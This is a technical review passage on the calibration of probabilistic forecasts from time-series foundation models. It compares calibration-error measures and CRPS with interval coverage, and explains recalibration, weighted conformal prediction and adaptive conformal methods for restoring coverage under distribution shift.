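*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) shows how much the measured calibration error depends on whether coverage is averaged across forecast horizons before or after the error is computed. Suppose that 95% of outcomes fall below the predicted 0.9 quantile one hour ahead, but only 85% do two hours ahead. Pooling both hours gives 90% coverage and an error of zero, while computing the absolute error for each hour and then averaging gives 0.05.

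The study applied three versions of the calibration error to 14 models on 55 data sets from GIFT-Eval. The first pools all forecast steps, and the second measures each step separately before averaging. The third also compares forecasts with similar predicted quantiles, so that errors on high and low predictions cannot cancel. These are the results for seven of the models:

| Model | All steps pooled | Each step separately | Each step, similar predictions |
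|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | 0.048 | 0.078 | 0.123 |
| TiRex | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.116 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | 0.051 | 0.080 | 0.120 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.123 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.125 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.149 |
| Sundial | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.196 |

Moirai-Large ranks first of the 14 models on pooled error but only joint sixth on the strictest measure, where Chronos-2 is nearly level with it. TiRex and Chronos-Bolt have pooled errors of about 0.05, which agrees with the results of Adler and colleagues, so the two studies differ mainly in what they count as an error. Sundial fails on every measure, and its 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes.

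Chance inflates the stricter measures, because even a perfectly calibrated model shows some error in a small group of cases. Correcting for this roughly halved the extra error from comparing similar predictions for most models, but that extra error was still statistically significant in 69% of the combinations of model and data set with enough forecasts. For example, when Moirai-Small predicted peaks in air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 0.1 quantile. When Chronos-T5-Small predicted traffic congestion, 29% of the measured speeds were above its 0.9 quantile. Both models had small errors when averaged over all forecasts, but they exaggerated the pollution peaks and congestion that a health authority or traffic controller would watch for.

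### Coverage and tails of the t0 models

Across the 97 tasks in GIFT-Eval, t0-alpha's 80% intervals contained 78.4% of outcomes, and its 50% intervals contained 47.8%. Its CRPS was 51% lower than that of the seasonal forecast, which is a weak reference because it gives only a single value. The larger t0-beta's CRPS was 53% lower, which placed it third among the foundation models that Meyer and colleagues compared.

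The benchmark used to score t0-alpha computes the CRPS from the nine quantiles between 0.1 and 0.9, so errors further out in the tails do not affect it. The released model has no quantiles beyond this range and returns its 0.9 quantile when a user asks for the 0.99 quantile. Only 89.3% of outcomes fell below that value. The interval between its supposed 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles should have contained 98% of outcomes but contained 78%. Adding exponential tails, calculated from the outermost quantiles without retraining, raised the coverage to 97% and left the benchmark score unchanged.

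Deleting a random half of the history in twelve of the tasks raised the CRPS by 31% for t0-alpha, 32% for TiRex and 18% for Chronos-2. But for deaths from COVID-19, t0-alpha scored 22% better with only the latest 64 values than with all 182, probably because the early pandemic followed different patterns.

### Where low CRPS and good coverage parted

In the weather experiments, CRPS and calibration mostly improved or worsened together. Overfitting worsened the CRPS and narrowed the ensemble. The extra task improved both CRPS and calibration, and the switch to the operational analysis made both slightly worse.

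Rankings by CRPS and by coverage differed more often when researchers compared different time-series models. On blood glucose, Adler and colleagues found that ARIMA had the best quantile loss, an approximation of the CRPS, although it was not the best calibrated. They regard this ranking as mistaken, but it is mistaken only about calibration, since a sharper forecast can be more useful overall even if its probabilities are somewhat off. On the twelve GIFT-Eval tasks, the 80% intervals of Chronos-2 contained 74% of outcomes and those of t0-alpha contained 80%, yet Chronos-2 has the better CRPS on the full benchmark.

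The clearest case comes from Texas. For the t0 report, the company Macrocosm tested six foundation models on hourly electricity prices from January 2024 to May 2026, with forecasts issued the morning before:

| Model | CRPS ($/MWh) | Coverage of 80% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 10.94 | 82% |
| Chronos-2 | 11.11 | 75% |
| t0-beta | 11.37 | 75% |
| t0-alpha | 11.50 | 74% |
| TiRex-2 | 12.08 | 76% |
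| TimesFM-2.5 | 13.26 | 81% |

TimesFM-3 did well on both CRPS and coverage. TimesFM-2.5 had the coverage closest to 80% but the worst CRPS. The t0 models' intervals covered some price peaks but missed the extreme spikes. A model's CRPS and coverage did not determine how much its forecasts were worth to a trader. Even when the best of five trading rules was chosen for each model in hindsight, TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex-2 earned less than a rule that used no forecast and sold electricity a day ahead every hour.

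Modest errors in interval width raise the CRPS very little, which explains much of the disagreement. If outcomes are normal and the forecast has the right mean, a forecast standard deviation that is 10% too small reduces the coverage of 80% intervals to 75% but raises the expected CRPS by just 0.3%. A standard deviation that is 20% too small reduces coverage to 69% and raises the expected CRPS by only 1.1%. The worst CRPS in the Texas table is 21% higher than the best, so differences in how well the models predict the price can easily outweigh differences in coverage.

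## Methods that restore coverage under shift, and what they cost

The right method for restoring coverage depends on what data are available from the new setting: a sample of outcomes, inputs alone, outcomes that arrive one at a time, or nothing. Most methods change the width of the intervals, and some restore coverage without improving the forecasts much.

### With outcomes from the new setting

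A hospital that has measured the true values for some of its own patients can correct the network's stated probabilities directly. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, recalibrate the predictive CDF in four steps:

1. For each labelled case, compute the PIT value F(y).
2. For each level p, find the share of PIT values at or below p.
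3. Fit an increasing function R to these shares. The authors recommend isotonic regression, which finds the closest function that never decreases.
4. For a new case, replace F(t) with R(F(t)) at every threshold t.

If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below their predicted 0.95 quantiles, then R(0.95) is 0.80. The old 0.95 quantile becomes the 0.80 quantile, and the new 0.95 quantile is higher.

For calibrated forecasts, the share in step 2 has a standard error of 5 percentage points at the median with 100 independent cases, and 1 point with 2,500. Kuleshov and colleagues acknowledge that a function R learned before a shift can make the quantiles worse, so the cases must come from the new setting.

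Their own tests on eight small data sets used random splits, so there was no shift. For a neural network with Monte Carlo dropout, the calibration error (a sum of squared differences between stated and observed frequencies) fell on all eight data sets, from an average of 0.125 to 0.030. For Bayesian linear regression, it fell on six and rose slightly on two. The tables don't include interval widths.

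Another option is to rerun split conformal prediction with errors from the new setting. A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 of them. The guarantee averages over possible calibration sets, and a small set can give intervals that are much too narrow:

| New outcomes | Half-width | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Largest error | 4.8 points | 14% |
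| 99 | 95th smallest error | 2.2 points | 2.5% |
| 999 | 950th smallest error | 0.7 points | Almost zero |

### The same coverage at different prices

The next table shows three shifts for a network that always predicts N(0, 1), assuming enough new outcomes to estimate R exactly. In the third, outcomes follow N(1, 1) at half the inputs and N(−1, 1) at the other half.

| Truth after the shift | Correction | Coverage of 95% interval | Width | Interval score | CRPS |
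|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 4) | None | 67% | 3.9 | 17.8 | 1.22 |
| N(0, 4) | R | 95% | 7.8 | 9.4 | 1.13 |
| N(1, 1) | None | 83% | 3.9 | 7.5 | 0.84 |
| N(1, 1) | R | 95% | 3.9 | 4.7 | 0.56 |
| Half N(1, 1), half N(−1, 1) | None | 83% | 3.9 | 7.5 | 0.84 |
| Half N(1, 1), half N(−1, 1) | One R for all inputs | 95% | 5.3 | 6.1 | 0.81 |
| Half N(1, 1), half N(−1, 1) | A separate R for each half | 95% | 3.9 | 4.7 | 0.56 |

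When the noise doubles, the correction doubles the interval width and almost halves the interval score. When every forecast is too low by the same amount, the correction moves the distribution without widening it. The CRPS falls by 8% in the first case and 32% in the second, as much as it would with retraining. When forecasts are too low in one half of the data and too high in the other, a single function R can only widen the distribution. This restores 95% coverage in each half but lowers the CRPS by only 3%.

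Dey, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Conditionally Calibrated Predictive Distributions by Probability-Probability Map*, let the correction depend on x. For each labelled case, they draw several random levels between 0 and 1 and record whether the PIT value is at or below each one. They train a network to predict this outcome from x and the level, and its output replaces R. They prove that the average squared difference between the corrected and the true CDF is at most a constant times the network's squared error. This average weights thresholds by how often outcomes occur there, so it is not quite the L2 CDF distance. The original forecast must also give some probability to every region where outcomes can fall.

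They tested the method on a simulated shift with one input, x. The original model predicted a normal distribution, while the new outcomes were skewed or heavy-tailed by an amount that varied with x. With 10,000 labelled cases from the new distribution, the corrected 90% intervals had close to nominal coverage at every x, while three conformal methods using the same data did not achieve this. In a problem with two inputs and no shift, the method needed about 2,000 cases, half of them for calibration.

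A correction this flexible is close to training a new model. In a test on predicting galaxy distances from brightness and colour, Dey and colleagues started with the same distribution for every galaxy and corrected it using about 44,000 labelled examples. This gave a slightly better density error than the benchmark's best specialised method (−10.71 against −10.60, where lower is better). Someone with that many labelled examples could also retrain the original network. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2026) lists output correction as one of five ways to adapt a pretrained forecasting model. The others are changing its weights, adding context to its input, combining several models and compressing the model.

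### With inputs but no outcomes

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that restores marginal coverage under covariate shift using the new inputs, without waiting for their outcomes, which often arrive much later. The method gives each calibration error a weight w, which is how many times as common its input is in the new data as in the old. It also gives the new case a weight and treats its unknown error as infinite. The half-width of the interval is the smallest error at which the cumulative share of weight reaches the nominal level.

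Suppose there are five calibration errors and the new case has weight 2:

| Error | Weight | Share of total weight | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 °C | 0.5 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 °C | 0.5 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 °C | 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 3 °C | 2 | 20% | 40% |
| 5 °C | 4 | 40% | 80% |
| Infinite (new case) | 2 | 20% | 100% |

A 60% interval extends 5 °C to either side of the prediction. If the rows were weighted equally, each would have a share of one sixth, and the interval would extend 3 °C to either side. The method works because, if we saw the six cases without knowing which was new, the probability that a given case is the new one would equal its share of the weight.

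A 90% interval is infinite in this example because the finite errors have only 80% of the weight. For a 95% interval to be finite, the calibration weights must add up to at least 19 times the weight of the new case. If the new inputs lie outside the range of the old ones, every calibration weight is zero, so the new case has all the weight and the interval is always infinite.

Unequal weights also make the result less stable. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is 8²/21.5 here, so the five errors are worth about three.

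In practice the weights have to be estimated. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones and use p/(1 − p) as the weight, where p is its estimated probability that an input is new. They tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with five inputs and a nominal level of 90%. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test data and repeated the experiment 5,000 times:

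| Test data | Weights | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | None | 90.2% |
| Shift | None | 82.2% |
| Shift | Exact | 90.8% |
| Shift | Estimated by logistic regression | 91.0% |
| Shift | Estimated by a random forest | 91.0% |

Coverage varied more between repetitions with weights than without, and the smaller effective sample size fully explained the difference. The weighted intervals were also longer than unweighted intervals based on the same effective number of errors, sometimes much longer when the random forest estimated the weights. This was an easy case because the true log-weights were linear in the inputs, as logistic regression assumes.

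In the earlier example, unfamiliar inputs rise from 10% to 50% of cases and coverage falls from 95% to 83%. With exact weights and plenty of data, the half-width grows from 2.33 to 3.85 °C and average coverage returns to 95%, with 99.99% for familiar inputs and 90% for unfamiliar ones. The interval score improves from 12.7 to 9.7, compared with 7.8 for intervals fitted to each group. The prediction at the centre of each interval does not change.

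Results were similar in the engineering benchmark by Lawal and colleagues. Under mild shift, weights raised coverage on the cases the method answered, most of all in the worst group. The air-quality data shifted over time, but the inputs did not include time. On these data, estimated weights gave 97% coverage, with intervals about a fifth wider than those from exact weights.

The guarantee of weighted conformal prediction still averages over calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) runs the method at a higher nominal level to give a stronger guarantee, which holds with high probability for the user's particular calibration set. Simple high-probability bounds can be very pessimistic. In one of the paper's examples, the weight is about 21 for a rare group of inputs and 0.99 for all others. A bound that depends on the largest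 weight is as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller, although the effective sample size falls by less than a quarter.

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also covers weighting for label shift, where the weights depend on how common each outcome is. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) applies weights to a conformal method that returns a whole distribution, so its CRPS can be computed.

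### With outcomes that arrive one by one

A temperature forecaster learns every day whether yesterday's interval was right. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, uses this to adjust a working error rate αₜ. The interval at time t is an ordinary conformal interval with nominal coverage 1 − αₜ. Once the outcome is known,

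αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where α is the target error rate, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. For 90% coverage and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers the working error rate by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005. After a miss at αₜ = 0.1, the next interval has a nominal coverage of 94.5%. Nine hits return it to 90%.

For any sequence of data, however the distribution changes, the share of misses over T steps differs from α by at most

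(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

This is because αₜ can never go far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the interval is infinite, so the next outcome must be a hit, which raises αₜ. Above 1, the interval is empty, so the next outcome must be a miss, which lowers αₜ. Since each hit and each miss moves αₜ by a fixed amount, the total increase from hits must nearly equal the total decrease from misses.

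With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the bound is 19/T, or 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 steps. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, it is 18 points after the same number of steps. A larger γ also makes the intervals adapt faster to a shift, but their widths are less stable.

The bound does not guarantee coverage on any given day. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the usual guarantee because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data. In the example above, three misses in a row would lower αₜ from 0.1 to −0.035, and at least the next seven intervals would be infinite.

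Gibbs and Candès also bound the coverage error at a single step, under a simple model of drift. If the working error rate that would give exact coverage moves by 0.0001 per step on average, the bound allows coverage to be off by about 12 percentage points at a typical step, even with the best step size in the most favourable case they consider. Actual errors may be much smaller.

Their main experiment predicted the size of daily stock price movements. They refitted a standard volatility model every day on the previous 1,250 trading days. Conformal intervals with a fixed error rate had coverage far from the target in some periods, such as the 2008 financial crisis for the mortgage company Fannie Mae. The adaptive rate kept coverage over any 500 days within the range expected from chance. They plot four stocks on which the fixed method clearly failed, but the adaptive method did well on all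 twelve they examined.

The result depended on dividing each error by the predicted volatility, which made errors from calm and turbulent periods comparable. Without this step, coverage varied much more, even with the adaptive rate. In a second test, on votes for Joe Biden in about 3,000 US counties, the adaptive method kept coverage near 90% as results moved from eastern to western time zones. The order of counties within each time zone was random, so the test only partly simulated election night. The main results for both tests show coverage but not interval width or interval score.

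Constant adjustment makes the intervals worse if nothing has changed. Suppose errors are normal and nominal coverage alternates between 85% and 95%. Average coverage is 90%, but the intervals are on average about 3% wider than constant 90% intervals, and their interval score is about 3% worse. This loss is therefore small unless the swings produce infinite intervals.

### Newer methods for data that arrive over time

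Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) show in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that guaranteeing long-run coverage can require widening or narrowing intervals that were already right. Over 10,000 independent cases, perfect 90% intervals miss 1,000 outcomes on average, with a standard deviation of 30. Adaptive conformal inference with a step size of 0.05 guarantees between 981 and 1,019 misses. The number of misses from perfect intervals would fall outside that range about half of the time, so the method must sometimes change them.

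They prove that a looser guarantee avoids this conflict. If the share of misses may differ from the target by on the order of 1/√T, a method can do as well on stable data as ordinary split conformal prediction, up to a constant factor. Any guarantee that tightens faster than 1/√T worsens performance on stable data. Their method runs split conformal prediction and overrides it only when the number of misses is about to exceed the limit.

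A simulation on stable data compared four step sizes for adaptive conformal inference, three of which shrank over time. Slower shrinking kept long-run coverage closer to 90% but made coverage at each step fluctuate more. The constant step size was extreme, as large as the full range of possible errors.

A looser limit may also slow the response to a real shift. Suppose the limit after 10,000 steps is 100 excess misses, there have been none so far, and coverage then drops from 90% to 50%. The override would begin only after about 250 more steps. Split conformal prediction would hardly have adapted by then, because nearly all its calibration errors would come from before the shift.

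*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) tests for shift by comparing coverage with the nominal level over blocks of time, because intervals based on outdated errors miss too often. In a block of 100 independent cases, the coverage of 90% intervals has a standard error of 3 points, so a drop to 80% is easy to detect. Checking many blocks can also reveal coverage that averages 90% but oscillates over time.

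All of these methods need the outcomes soon after the forecasts. Gibbs and Candès leave delayed outcomes and outcomes that arrive in large batches as open problems. Lawal and colleagues say it is an open question how few outcomes such methods would need to restore coverage after a regime change in engineering data.

### With nothing from the new setting

Without new data, a model can only widen its intervals as inputs move away from the training data, or make no prediction. Neither guarantees coverage without an assumption, because the training data do not determine f outside their range.

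Assuming a limit on how fast f changes is enough to restore coverage. Suppose a network was trained on weather stations up to 1,000 m above sea level, and its 95% intervals at that height are plus or minus 4 °C. Assume also that the average temperature changes by at most 1 °C per 100 m and that the noise stays the same. The average at 1,500 m then differs from the average at 1,000 m by at most 5 °C, so an interval of plus or minus 9 °C around the network's 1,000 m prediction contains at least 95% of outcomes at 1,500 m.

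If the true drop is 0.65 °C per 100 m and errors are normal, the original interval would contain 64% of outcomes at 1,500 m and have an interval score of 28. The widened interval would contain 99.8% and score 18, while a correctly centred interval would score 9.5. When cold air collects in the valley on a winter night, temperature can rise quickly with height, and then the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

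Choosing a kernel for a Gaussian process involves a similar but less visible assumption. When Lawal and colleagues chose the kernel by validation on the old data, the interval score of the conformal Gaussian process got 419% worse in the ship turbine task and 60% better in the heating task. They suggest taking assumptions from physics instead, such as a known limit or a quantity that can only increase with age.

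Returning an infinite interval when the data can't support a finite one avoids false confidence, but it makes the average interval score infinite. Weighted conformal prediction did this in 85% of cases under the most severe shifts tested. If a forecaster used climatology for those cases and had a skill of 43% on the rest, overall skill would be 6%, assuming that all cases were equally hard for climatology.

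### Whether the repaired forecasts were more useful

Higher coverage did not reliably bring better interval scores. Under severe shift in the same benchmark, the conformal Gaussian process had the highest coverage of the methods that always answered, at 75%, and an average rank of 5.0 out of 11 on the interval score. The quantile forest had 55% coverage and a slightly better average rank of 4.4, though the difference in rank could easily be due to chance.

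Tests of these methods rarely report the CRPS. The closest comparison is in *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (2021), which scores recalibrated models on pinball loss as well as calibration. Its method is designed to achieve good calibration with very little loss of accuracy relative to the original model, but the paper tests it on standard regression data rather than under shift.

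Kuleshov and colleagues measured how useful forecasts were by the profit of a simulated grocery store that uses them to order a perishable product. They used real sales from four stores, with data from 2014 to May 2016 for training and from June to December 2016 for testing. Average profit per store was $61,690 with the recalibrated network, 1.3% more than with a deep ensemble ($60,894) and 2.7% more than with a network that used a refined form of dropout ($60,082). The study does not report the same network's profit before recalibration, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better calibration.
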